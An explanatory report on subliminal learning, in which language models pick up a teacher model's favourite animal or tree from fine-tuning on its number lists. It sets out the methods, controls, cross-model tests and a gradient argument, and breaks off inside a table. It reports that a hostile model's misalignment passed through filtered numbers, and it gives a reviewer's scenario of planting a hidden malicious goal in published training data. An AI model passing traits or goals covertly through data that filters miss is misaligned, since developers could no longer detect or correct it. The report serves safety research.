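# Animal and tree preferences passed between language models through number sequences

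## Distillation, prompted teachers and the terms of the experiment

Subliminal learning is a language model's acquisition of another model's trait from training data whose content is unrelated to that trait. Alex Cloud, a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues described it under that name in a preprint of July 2025, and Nature published their paper in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The journal's press release, carried by Nature Asia as *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), describes their best-known example. A model trained only on numbers from a second model with a favourite animal or tree later named that favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a model whose number source had no favourite. The claim surprised people because developers routinely train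 new models on the answers of existing ones and rely on filters to remove unwanted traits, yet a list of three-digit numbers seems to contain nothing about a favourite animal, such as the owl, that a filter could detect.

When the preprint came out, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy raised the suspicion, in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, that some trace of the owls might have stayed in the data. Cloud's team acknowledged the possibility but maintained that the effect appeared without such traces. Judging that dispute, and the later ones about why the effect occurs, requires some knowledge of how these models learn and how researchers score them. In this research, a model's "preference" means only that its answers name one animal or tree more often than others.

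### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the technique to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 trained small classifiers on synthetic data from large ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean later named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They were concerned that a large model, or a committee of models, may be too slow to serve to many users. A small model that copies it can take its place.

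Their version had the student learn from all of the teacher's probabilities, not just its top answer. An image classifier that recognises a photograph of a BMW still gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio of those two probabilities carries information about how the classifier generalises, which is missing when a student is trained only on the label "BMW".

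That method is usually unavailable with commercial language models, because the companies return text but not the probabilities. The common substitute, according to *SODA* (2026), is to collect prompts, record the teacher's responses and train the student on the pairs. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) notes that a student trained this way never receives the teacher's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), internal states, token scores or training data.

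The number-list experiments use the text-only method. The student's training data records that the teacher wrote 412 after a certain list, but not that 417 was almost as likely. Over thousands of lists, however, the frequencies of the numbers come to approximate the teacher's probabilities, so the student can still learn part of what Hinton and colleagues wanted to pass on directly.

In the basic design, the teacher and the student both come from a single unmodified model, the reference model, and have the same size and starting weights. The experiments therefore don't compress a large model into a smaller one, as ordinary distillation does.

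### Tokens, prediction and fine-tuning

A language model takes in and puts out text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks, digits or short runs of digits. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here i is the token whose probability is being calculated, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens j. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher value makes the probabilities more even, and a value close to zero gives nearly all the probability to the top-scoring token. To write text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the calculation. The same question can therefore get different answers, so researchers find a model's "favourite animal"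 by asking many times and counting the answers.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a model that already works and continues its training on pairs of a prompt x and a desired completion y. In the notation of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, the training adjusts the weights so as to maximise

Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token yₜ of every completion. In words, each token of the completion should become more probable given the prompt and the completion's earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for a continuation of 208, 641, 377 and the teacher wrote 519, 862. Training then nudges the student's weights so that 519 becomes a little more likely after that prompt, and 862 a little more likely after the prompt and 519. The prompt's own tokens do not count towards the score in the set-up of van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing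 and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, a group at the University of Zurich.

No term in that objective concerns animals, but the same weights produce both the numbers and the answer to a question about animals, so training on the numbers can change the answer. We should expect almost any fine-tuning to change stated preferences somewhat, and this report calls such a change drift if it occurs whatever the teacher preferred. Cloud's team made the narrower claim that the student shifts towards the particular animal its teacher favoured. Researchers therefore train a control, the neutral-number student, in the same way on number lists from a teacher that had no preference prompt.

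### How a prompt makes a teacher

Researchers usually give the teacher its preference through a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. According to *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), such prompts are generally understood to apply throughout the conversation and to take precedence over conflicting instructions in other messages. In an example from *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a system-level instruction rules out content about real public figures, so the model should decline when a user asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift.

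For an owl teacher, the Zurich group's prompt begins "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The researchers also tell the model to let this love influence its answers. They then ask it for lists of numbers, which it writes with the owl prompt still at the start of its input.

This text changes the output without touching a single weight. A language model computes the probability of the next token given everything before it, and the system prompt is simply more of what comes before. If Φ₀ stands for the weights of the reference model and s for the system prompt, the teacher is

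P(y | s, x), computed with Φ₀

and the untrained student is

P(y | x), computed with Φ₀.

When s is removed, the teacher is the reference model again. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change because it replaces Φ₀ with Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the sum of all the adjustments. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) draws the same distinction between prompting, which gives the model's distribution of text given some context, and fine-tuning, which changes the distribution the model has without that context.

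That paper also proposes context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with it. This saves the room and computation that a long prompt takes up every time someone uses the model. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) points out that, unlike in classical distillation, the teacher and student start with identical weights and differ in the input they receive. The number-list experiment has the same structure. It trains the student, which never sees the owl prompt, to write the numbers that the reference model writes with that prompt.

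Viewing the experiment as distillation makes the result less mysterious, because a student that matched the prompted teacher on every request would also match it on questions about favourite animals. But the student trains only on number requests, and matching the teacher on those does not guarantee matching it on anything else. Nief, Fu and colleagues at the University of Chicago observe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that a natural solution to the training task would be to memorise the distribution of the teacher's digits. A student that did this would reproduce the number lists without acquiring a preference for owls. The main thing to explain is why training ever produces a student that matches the teacher more broadly.

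Researchers can make a teacher by prompting a model, fine-tuning the preference into it, or adding a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that shifts its behaviour. Published descriptions differ on how researchers made the original owl teacher. Scientific American reports that they fine-tuned it, while Nature Asia reports that they prompted it. Prompting is more likely, because the Chicago paper's summary of the preprint also describes a prompted teacher.

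### LoRA and the meaning of rank

The student's fine-tuning can take more than one form. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, and for a model like GPT-3, with 175 billion of them, each new task then leaves its owner with another 175 billion numbers to store. Hu and colleagues devised low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid this. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and for each matrix that LoRA adapts the formula is

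W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is the frozen original, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W₀ and can be added to it. The researcher picks the rank r, which is normally far smaller than d or k, and the constant α, which scales BA. The Zurich and Chicago groups both set α equal to r in their main runs, so the factor α/r is 1. At the start of training, A holds random values and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the student is an exact copy of the reference model.

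A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 entries, or roughly 0.4% as many.

The rank r limits the variety of changes the adapter can make. A first reduces the incoming activation vector to r numbers. B then multiplies each of its r columns by one of those numbers and adds the results, so the change in the output is a mixture of the same r columns for every input. At rank 1 there is only one column, so every input shifts the output along the same line, and only the size and sign of the shift can vary. At rank 8 the change can point anywhere in an eight-dimensional space.

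The rank does not limit the size of the change. A rank-8 student has more than eight directions in total, because both groups attach adapters to the attention and feed-forward matrices throughout the network, and each adapter has its own eight. Hu and colleagues chose small ranks because they hypothesized that the weight changes needed for a new task are low-rank. They also note that raising the rank r to the full rank of the original matrices, with adapters on all of them, roughly recovers what full fine-tuning can express.

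When a student is trained on number lists, r therefore helps determine how it can fit the numbers. A low rank may leave no room to learn the teacher's digit habits one by one and favour a broader change that produces many of them at once. Whether that happens has to be tested by experiment, and the Chicago paper's title shows how important its authors think the question is.

### Target rate and log-odds ratio

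The simplest score for a student is the target rate, the share of its answers to preference questions that name the teacher's favourite. Both groups ask 50 differently worded questions 100 times each, for 5,000 answers. If a hypothetical teacher favoured otters and 700 of its student's 5,000 answers contained the word "otter", the target rate would be 14%. A computer counts these answers by searching for the word, which can cause problems. Nief and colleagues mention "wolverine", which counts as a miss for a student whose teacher favoured wolves.

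A target rate means little until there is another to set beside it. The difference in percentage points between the student and the neutral-number student is one comparison. The log-odds ratio is another, and the Zurich group reports its main comparisons in that form. The odds of an answer with probability p are p/(1 − p), so an answer that comes up 20% of the time has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. With p₁ for the student's target rate and p₀ for the neutral-number student's, the log-odds ratio is

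ln [ (p₁/(1 − p₁)) / (p₀/(1 − p₀)) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Zero means no difference, a positive value means that the student of the otter teacher says "otter" more often, and a negative value means that it says it less often. If the rates are 30% and 10%, the odds are 0.429 and 0.111, their ratio is 3.86 and the log-odds ratio is 1.35.

The same results can rank differently under the two comparisons. The figures in this table are again invented, and the gain in each row is 20 percentage points.

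| Neutral-number student | Student of the otter teacher | Odds ratio | Log-odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 26.3 | 3.27 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.86 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 60% | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| 79% | 99% | 26.3 | 3.27 |

A rise from 1% to 21% multiplies the odds by 26, while a rise from 40% to 60% only a little more than doubles them. The Zurich group itself warns that the measure depends heavily on the baseline and can be very large for an answer that the control student almost never gives. The last row shows that the same rise in percentage points also multiplies the odds by more near 100% than in the middle of the range.

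The log-odds ratio is still worth using because of how the softmax works. Suppose that "otter" is a single token, the temperature is 1, and training raises only the logit of "otter". The log-odds of "otter" then rise by the same amount as its logit. An increase of 1.35 takes a model from 10% to 30%, but takes a model that started at 1% only to about 3.8%. In this simplified case, the log-odds ratio measures how much training raised the logit, while the change in percentage points measures the effect on the model's answers. Real target rates pool many questions and sometimes include answers of several tokens, so the correspondence is only approximate.

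The log-odds ratio is unstable, however, when the baseline is tiny. Suppose the otter student's target rate is 20%. If the neutral-number student outputs "otter" once in 5,000 answers, the log-odds ratio is 7.13. If it outputs "otter" three times, the ratio is 6.03. Those two extra answers lower the ratio by 1.10, while the gain in percentage points barely changes, from 19.98 to 19.94. If the neutral-number student never outputs "otter", the ratio is undefined.

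## The first experiment: an owl-loving teacher and its number lists

Cloud's team came to number lists by accident, according to Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*, which interviewed co-author Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology. The researchers were studying a chatbot that had turned hostile after training on flawed code. When they asked it for random numbers, it kept producing figures such as 666 and 420. They removed the numbers with unpleasant associations and trained a second model on the rest, and it began to misbehave too. The published study also reports transfer through code and written-out reasoning.

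A liking for owls makes a cleaner test than hostility because it is harmless, a computer can count how often it appears, and few people could name a number associated with owls.

### From the preference prompt to the favourite-animal question

Graphcore Research, a chip maker's research group, summarizes the preprint in *Subliminal Learning* and divides the procedure into six steps: pick a reference model, pick a trait, make the teacher, collect its data, filter the data and train the student. Later papers supply much of the detail, because van der Weijden and colleagues reran the experiment using the original code with few changes.

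The owl prompt in that code ends with the instruction "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal." The researchers can make an eagle teacher by changing only the animal's name.

The researchers then ask the teacher for numbers. In an example from Nief and colleagues, the prompt contains the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 and a request for additional random three-digit numbers, separated by a comma and a space. The Chicago group counts about 640,000 possible such requests. The Zurich group collects 30,000 replies from each teacher at temperature 1.

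A filter discards every reply that breaks the format, which Graphcore gives as between one and ten positive integers from 0 to 999. A reply of "412, 533, 654" passes, but adding a word would make it fail, and so would including the number 1,412. The Zurich group keeps 10,000 passing replies for each teacher, so every student gets the same amount of training even if one teacher breaks the format more often than another.

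The remaining replies become the student's training examples. In an illustrative example from the Chicago paper, the prompt is to continue the sequence 145, 267, 389, and the completion is 412, 533, 654. The preference can reach the student only through the teacher's choice of numbers.

The owl student in the main experiment was trained on OpenAI's computers. A customer uploads a file of prompts and completions and gets back the name of a new model, which the customer can query but not inspect. OpenAI's guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, so 10,000 number lists make a large training set by its standards. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the original owl student had a LoRA adapter or new values for all its weights, and Nief and colleagues'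 explanation of the effect depends on that difference.

Finally, the researchers question the student without any preference prompt. One of the Zurich group's 50 wordings is "In one word, what is your favorite animal?" Science in Poland reports that the model's preferred animal changed from the dolphin to the owl after training on the owl teacher's numbers. The change can also affect the tone of an answer. Nief and colleagues describe students of cat-loving teachers that reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

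### What each control rules out

Cloud's team asked the reference model the same questions before any fine-tuning, to check whether it already named owls often. If it did, a student's frequent owl answers might not come from its teacher's preference.

Another possible cause is drift, a change in the model's answers that comes from training on numbers of any kind. For example, thousands of short numerical replies could weaken the model's habit of answering "dolphin", and another animal would replace it. The neutral-number student measures this effect. If it names owls far less often than the owl teacher's student does, number training alone cannot explain the difference.

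But only one of the two sets of lists comes from a model whose input starts with an emotional instruction about an animal. Any instruction of that kind, whatever the animal, might alter the numbers in a way that pushes students towards owls. Students of teachers that love other animals can be used to test this. If the owl teacher's student often names owls and the eagle teacher's student rarely does, the particular animal in the prompt must matter.

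Van der Weijden and colleagues found this control in the original paper's chart for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from Alibaba. It is a light-blue bar that the legend omits, and it is near zero for all but one or two animals. The caption that Graphcore reproduces for the chart of OpenAI's model lists only the reference model and the neutral-number student as baselines.

Arithmetic fills part of that gap. Suppose every preference prompt had the same general effect, so the students of five different teachers all ended up with the same mixture of favourites. If each answer names one animal, the five animals' shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so on average students would name their own teacher's animal at most 20% of the time. If owls made up over 60% of the answers, the other four animals would share less than 40%. A general effect could therefore produce one large rise or several small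 ones, but not a large rise for every teacher's animal.

None of these controls distinguishes liking owls from merely tending to mention them. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, make this objection to earlier work, in which every teacher with a preference favoured its animal. The group, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added teachers whose prompt told them to hate the animal or colour. It trained each student on 100,000 lists of two-digit numbers, using Qwen3-VL-8B, an Alibaba model that handles images and text. The table gives the share of students' answers that named the teacher's animal or colour as a favourite or, for cats, as an animal they love.

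| Animal or colour | Teacher loves it | Teacher hates it |
|---|---|---|
| Owl | 9% | 0% |
| Crimson | 65% | 3% |
| Cat | 42% | 39% |

The teacher's attitude made a clear difference to the students' answers for owls and crimson, but almost none for cats. The untrained model named a cat as an animal it loves in 8% of answers, while students of cat-hating teachers did so nearly five times as often. When the researchers asked the three students of cat-hating teachers which animal they hate, two almost never named a cat and the third did so in 60% of its answers. Even the students of owl-hating teachers gave "owl" a higher probability than the untrained model did, although they did not name it in their sampled answers.

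These results come from another model and a larger training set, so they don't establish what happened in the original experiment, though they do weaken the usual description of it. Cloud's design can show that a student came to name owls as its favourite, but not whether the numbers carried the teacher's approval of owls or only the subject of owls.

### How large the effect was

Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* gives the headline figures, over 60% against 12%, for owls specifically. With 60% as the student's rate, the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds for 12% are 0.12/0.88, or about 0.136. The log-odds ratio is therefore

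ln (1.5 / 0.136) = ln 11 ≈ 2.4

Training on the owl teacher's numbers multiplied the odds of an owl answer by about 11, a log-odds ratio of about 2.4. The true value is probably a little higher, because the student's rate is reported only as "over" 60%. A rate of 65% would give a log-odds ratio of 2.6. Rounding in the baseline matters less, since a baseline of 11.5% would give 2.45 and one of 12.5% would give 2.35. Log-odds ratios are unreliable when the control student almost never gives the answer, but the baseline here is high enough to avoid that problem.

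The 12% probably comes from a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, not from the reference model. The journal's press release on Nature Asia states this explicitly. Live Science reports the same, though it may have relied on the press release. If the 12% does come from that student, the comparison already allows for the effect of training on numbers. If it came from the reference model, the gap of 48 percentage points would include any drift caused by that training.

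Sources differ on which model the experiment used. Nature Asia and Live Science name GPT-4.1, and van der Weijden and colleagues say the main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fine-tuning. But the chart caption that Graphcore reproduces lists both teacher and student as GPT-4.1 nano, a separate model in the same family. Brodsky's IBM article *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, which includes an interview with Cloud, also names GPT-4.1 nano as a model that passed a trait to another copy of itself.

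The press accounts most likely shortened the model's name. A caption written for a particular chart is more reliable on this point than a summary for the general public. But Graphcore was describing the preprint, while the figures of 60% and 12% come from reports on the journal version, and the team could have repeated the experiment on the larger model in between. There is good evidence that the preprint's animal chart shows results for GPT-4.1 nano, but the two headline percentages only probably come from that model.

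That chart covers five animals, including owls, and a companion chart covers five trees. Graphcore reports that the student moved towards its teacher's favourite in every case, but gives no percentages for individual animals. Science in Poland mentions eagles among the successes. Nief and colleagues, summarising the preprint, call the effect reliable for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and much less consistent for the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These sources document the direction of the effect better than how much it varied, so owls may be a typical case or the most striking of the five.

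Cloud's team calculated the chart's error bars, which are 95% confidence intervals, from only three runs with different random seeds. All of one student's answers come from the same weights, so asking it thousands of questions shows how often that student names owls, but not whether a second student would do the same. Three runs are enough to detect a rise of 48 points if they roughly agree, but they give only a rough estimate of how much the result varies between runs.

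Sztyber-Betley nevertheless told Science in Poland that "this is a weak effect". She was talking about text in general, and added that not every paragraph written by an AI system contains a hidden message. The laboratory conditions favour transfer because the teacher is prompted to let its preference influence every answer, and the student starts as the same model and trains only on thousands of that teacher's replies. An elevenfold change in the odds under those conditions does not show how much a few stray paragraphs in a mixed training set would affect a model.

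### What the filter can remove

Hickok suspected that some trace of the owls had stayed in the data. The format rule removes every word, emoji and explanation, so the teacher cannot mention owls in a list that passes, or spell the word out in letters. This almost entirely rules out any trace that a reader would recognise as being about owls. Brodsky reports that the researchers also checked examples by hand, and that those they judged neutral still passed on the trait.

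The strict format does not limit which of the 1,000 possible numbers the teacher puts in each position. Each number can therefore carry nearly 10 bits of information (one bit is a choice between two equally likely options), a list of ten numbers almost 100 bits, and 10,000 such lists about a million. Singling out one animal among a thousand takes only ten bits, so the lists have far more room than a preference for owls would need. This does not mean that they contain a signal or that the teacher composes a coded message.

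A small bias would be hard to notice. Suppose, as an invented example, that the owl prompt raises the probability of 121 at each position from 0.10% to 0.13%. A training set of 10,000 lists with ten numbers each contains 100,000 numbers, so 121 should appear about 130 times instead of 100. No single list would look odd, so a filter that examines lists one at a time would miss the bias. An auditor who counted the whole set and knew the normal frequencies exactly would see an excess of about three standard deviations, but among 1,000 different numbers, one or two would exceed their normal frequency by that much by chance. Fine-tuning adds up small updates from every number in every list, whether or not any number's excess is statistically significant.

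Sztyber-Betley told Science in Poland that the owl-loving model often generated the number 121, and that figure 121 in *Birds of America*, a nineteenth-century book of bird illustrations, shows a snowy owl. The eagle-loving model generated 747, which she connected with the Boeing 747. If such links explain the transfer, the lists did contain owl-related content, and the format filter would not remove any of it.

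The anecdotes are weak evidence for that explanation. Someone who already knows that a number came from an owl teacher can search through sources such as plate numbers, dates and aircraft until they find a connection. A number can also appear often without carrying the preference. A test on a second model gives a better reason to doubt the explanation. Brodsky reports that lists from GPT-4.1 nano had no such effect on a student built on Qwen2.5. If both models had learned the link from public text about a famous book, it should have worked on both. The test does not rule out associations peculiar to one model, but Graphcore lists these too among the explanations that the paper rejects.

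The paper concludes, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that filtering "may be insufficient to prevent this transmission, even in principle". The experiment supports this for filters that look for content related to the trait, because the lists contain none that a reader could recognise. It is weaker evidence against other methods, such as comparing a teacher's data with that of the reference model or replacing the data altogether.

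### The authors' limits and a reviewer's comment

Nature Asia reports that Cloud's team acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simplistic traits, and called for further research into how more complex ones might pass between models. A student can score highly on the owl test by becoming more likely to give one word in answer to one kind of question. A political outlook or a habit of deceiving users would have to appear in many different situations, so researchers cannot predict from how often a student names owls whether number lists would transmit such traits.

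The other limit is the mechanism, about which Cloud told Brodsky, "We don't know exactly how it works." His team did offer a mathematical argument. As Brodsky describes it, one step of training on a teacher's outputs moves a student towards the teacher's behaviour if the two began from the same initial weights. The argument makes some transfer less surprising, but it does not show which numbers are responsible or how much hundreds of training steps will change the student's answer to a question about animals.

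Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reviewed the study for Nature and gave Live Science his personal view of it. He compared the student model to someone taking a class in underwater basket weaving. The professor talks only about baskets but is privately an alcoholic and a gambler, and some of the students later develop the same addictions. Hollinsworth said this would be very surprising in people but "is exactly what happens with LLMs".

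The comparison shows how irrelevant the lesson seems, but it leaves out the condition the experiment depends on, which is that the student model starts as a copy of the model that wrote the numbers. The professor's students are separate people with their own histories. Sztyber-Betley's own analogy, a pupil who picks up a mathematics teacher's accent, is closer in one respect, because the accent is present in every sentence of the lesson even though it has nothing to do with mathematics.

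Hollinsworth worried that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal, use it to write training data that others find useful, and publish the data. If other people then fine-tuned the same base model on that data, their models might acquire the goal. He thought accidents were more likely than deliberate misuse at the largest AI companies. The owl experiment makes this kind of attack more plausible, but it transferred only a preference for an animal, which is very different from a working malicious goal.

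### Whether anyone can still rerun it

Van der Weijden and colleagues say they used only open-weight models because the GPT-4.x fine-tuning service used in the original study is no longer available. OpenAI's notices describe a more gradual closure. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page as of August 2026 and from the schedule OpenAI posted in mid-November.

| Date | What closes |
|---|---|
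| 7 May 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had never run fine-tuning |
| 2 July 2026 | New training jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | GPT-4.1 nano, including its fine-tuned versions |
| 6 January 2027 | New training jobs for all remaining customers |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4.1, including its fine-tuned versions |

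The Zurich group's statement has been accurate since May for laboratories that had never used the service. It was too broad for active customers, who could still train some models in November. GPT-4.1 nano was very probably not one of those models. OpenAI had scheduled its shutdown for 23 October, and by mid-November it was no longer on the list of coming shutdowns, as expected if the shutdown had gone ahead.

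The uncertainty about the original model affects whether the experiment can still be repeated. If the headline result came from GPT-4.1 nano, nobody can repeat it through OpenAI or put new questions to the owl students that Cloud's team trained there. If it came from GPT-4.1, an active customer could still train a new student before 6 January 2027 and question it until the model itself shuts down about a week after that date. Microsoft's Foundry service allows training on GPT-4.1 nano until the base model retires, and trained models can run for another year. This may give researchers more time, but a different result there could reflect a difference between the two companies' training procedures.

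A newer OpenAI model could not adequately replace the original, because the effect depends on which model the teacher and student share. If the experiment failed on the new model, that would show that the new model behaves differently, but it would not disprove the original result. Saved number lists would not solve the problem either, because the student trained on them must be a copy of the model that wrote them. Independent researchers can test the general claim on open-weight models and can also examine the weights, which OpenAI never allowed. The original team's own runs will probably remain the only evidence for the figure of over 60% for owls.

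## Teachers and students built on different models

In the owl experiment, the student starts with the same weights as its teacher. Cloud's team also trained students built on other models, and accounts of the study agree that the preference mostly did not pass to them. Graphcore Research reports no reliable effect across different base models or initializations, and Nature Asia writes that the effect "mainly occurs" when teacher and student are the same model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, confirms that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

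That failure may not be due to the difference between the models, because a Qwen student might have acquired little from any teacher. Nief and colleagues describe the effect as much less consistent in open-weight models, even when the student learns from a copy of itself.

Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing* mentions an exception for "behaviorally matched base models". It says transfer generally required either these or a shared initialization, but it doesn't define the phrase, which seems to mean models that respond alike to the same inputs, whatever their weights. Scientific American instead says the networks had to be very similar, for example separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. Such versions started from the same weights and probably still have nearly the same ones, which models that merely behave alike need not have.

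### Which mixed pairs passed a preference

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested mixed pairs far more widely, using small models with well-documented training histories. Most are Pythia models with 160 million weights, and the others are a Pythia with 410 million and OLMo models with about a billion. These models only continue text, so the researchers made each teacher by fine-tuning a model on 50 openings such as "My favorite animal is the", completed with the target animal. They trained students on 10,000 of the teacher's number lists, then measured the probability each student gave to the animal after 50 different openings. Control students trained on numbers from the model without the preference.

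The table shows the share of students that assigned the target animal a higher probability than every control did, and how far those students typically exceeded their matched controls.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
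| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row contains far more successes than chance would produce. In the pairs that mix Pythia with OLMo, 774 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 229 only one time in twenty. A preference can therefore pass through numbers between models that share neither weights nor architecture, though the effect is usually weak. The percentages pool many training settings, and the strongest mixed Pythia results often came after long training that also made the student worse at handling ordinary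 text.

"Initial weights" in the table are a model's random values before pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from ordinary text. Two models can start with the same initial weights and have different weights after pretraining. Only the same-model rows match the owl experiment, in which teacher and student are identical when fine-tuning begins.

Tang and colleagues also found that swapping which model was the teacher and which was the student could greatly change how much of a preference passed between them. Numbers from a teacher built on one half-trained version of Pythia gave students built on later versions a stronger preference than they gave students built on that same version. So we can't infer from the failed transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen whether a Qwen teacher would pass a preference to a GPT-4.1 student.

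Dubiński and colleagues tested whether a skill, rather than a preference, could pass between different models. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated instructions. Students built on the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% correct to 44.1% in one set-up and 59.8% in another. A student built on Nemotron, an Nvidia model, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

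Some reports of easier transfer between different models involve training data richer than number sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that a trait can pass between models when the requests to the teacher cover a broad range of subjects, but prose answers can contain content related to the trait. In a second set of experiments, Tang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token in ordinary text. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, but this method can show the student the teacher's raised probability for "bear". In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the smaller Pythia model to a larger one once the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison.

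### Why this counts against a universal meaning

Tang and colleagues gave the same number lists to students built on different models, and the results differed greatly. Nearly all the students built on the same Pythia model as the teacher rose above every control, typically by 35 points, while most students built on a differently initialized Pythia did not. This suggests that the lists did not carry a message about owls that any capable model could read.

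Differences in how models split numbers into tokens may have contributed to the failure with Qwen. A teacher's tendency to write 121 as a single token could be hard to pick up for a student that splits it into three digits. But tokenization cannot explain the gap among the 160-million-weight Pythia models, which share a tokenizer.

Some transfer did cross between models, so a weaker version of the universal reading remains possible, in which models that learn from similar text come to share a few associations between numbers and animals. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, give a reason to doubt that such associations explain much of the transfer. They trained models on uniformly random numbers without a teacher, and changed the models' favourite animals by excluding selected numbers from the training objective. The most effective numbers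 differed between models, even those that followed the same training recipe with different random seeds. A link that came from a famous book or aircraft should not depend on the seed. Their note is preliminary, and its set-up differs from the owl experiment, but it suggests that most of these links are accidents of a particular model's weights.

### The first-order argument for shared weights

Scientific American compares a neural network to pushpins joined by strings: pulling one string towards its position in the teacher also drags other parts of the student closer. A short derivation makes this precise. Let θ₀ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let fine-tuning move the teacher to θ₀ + D. Write f(θ) for the outputs, such as logits, that a model with weights θ gives on the training inputs. J is the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights,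 taken at θ₀, with one row for each output and one column for each weight. If D is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

f(θ₀ + D) − f(θ₀) ≈ JD

The student tries to reduce the squared error

L(θ) = ½ ‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + D)‖²

At θ₀ the gradient of this error is J′(f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + D)), or about −J′JD, where J′ is the transpose of J. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient by an amount that depends on the learning rate η, which is positive. The student's first step is therefore

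step ≈ ηJ′JD

To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, take its inner product with D:

D′(ηJ′JD) = η(JD)′(JD) = η‖JD‖² ≥ 0

The result is a sum of squares multiplied by a positive number, so it is never negative. It is zero only if JD is zero, meaning the teacher's shift has no first-order effect on its outputs for these inputs. The algebra doesn't depend on what the outputs are about, so training on numbers can move weights that also affect answers about animals.

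Real students train on sampled numbers by maximizing log-probability, not by minimizing squared error. With enough samples, the conclusion still holds to first order, because the softmax only inserts a matrix between J′ and J, and this matrix cannot make the inner product negative.

The guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from different weights than the teacher. Let K be the student's own matrix of derivatives, and let g be the difference between the two models' outputs before the teacher acquired its preference. The student's step becomes ηK′(g + JD), whose inner product with D can have either sign. If the two models have different numbers of weights, the inner product is undefined. Two models matched on behaviour would have a small g, but K could still differ from J. The derivation gives a sufficient condition for alignment, so the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues found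 between different models does not contradict it.

It also covers only one step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, derive the same formula and point out that it does not guarantee anything about later updates, because by then the student has moved and J has changed. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same criticism of the original theory. In small image classifiers, Zhang and Chen found that students improved as their teachers moved further from the shared starting point, then got worse once the teachers had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

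### Alignment without the trait

A positive inner product describes the weights as a whole, but a preference may depend on only some of them. For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a higher w₂ means a stronger liking for owls. The student starts at (0, 0), and the teacher's shift is D = (1, 1). For this model, J is the input (x₁, x₂). The last column of the table shows the student's weights after it trains on that one input until its output equals the teacher's.

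| Training input | Output gap, JD | Direction of the step, J′JD | Inner product with D | Final weights |
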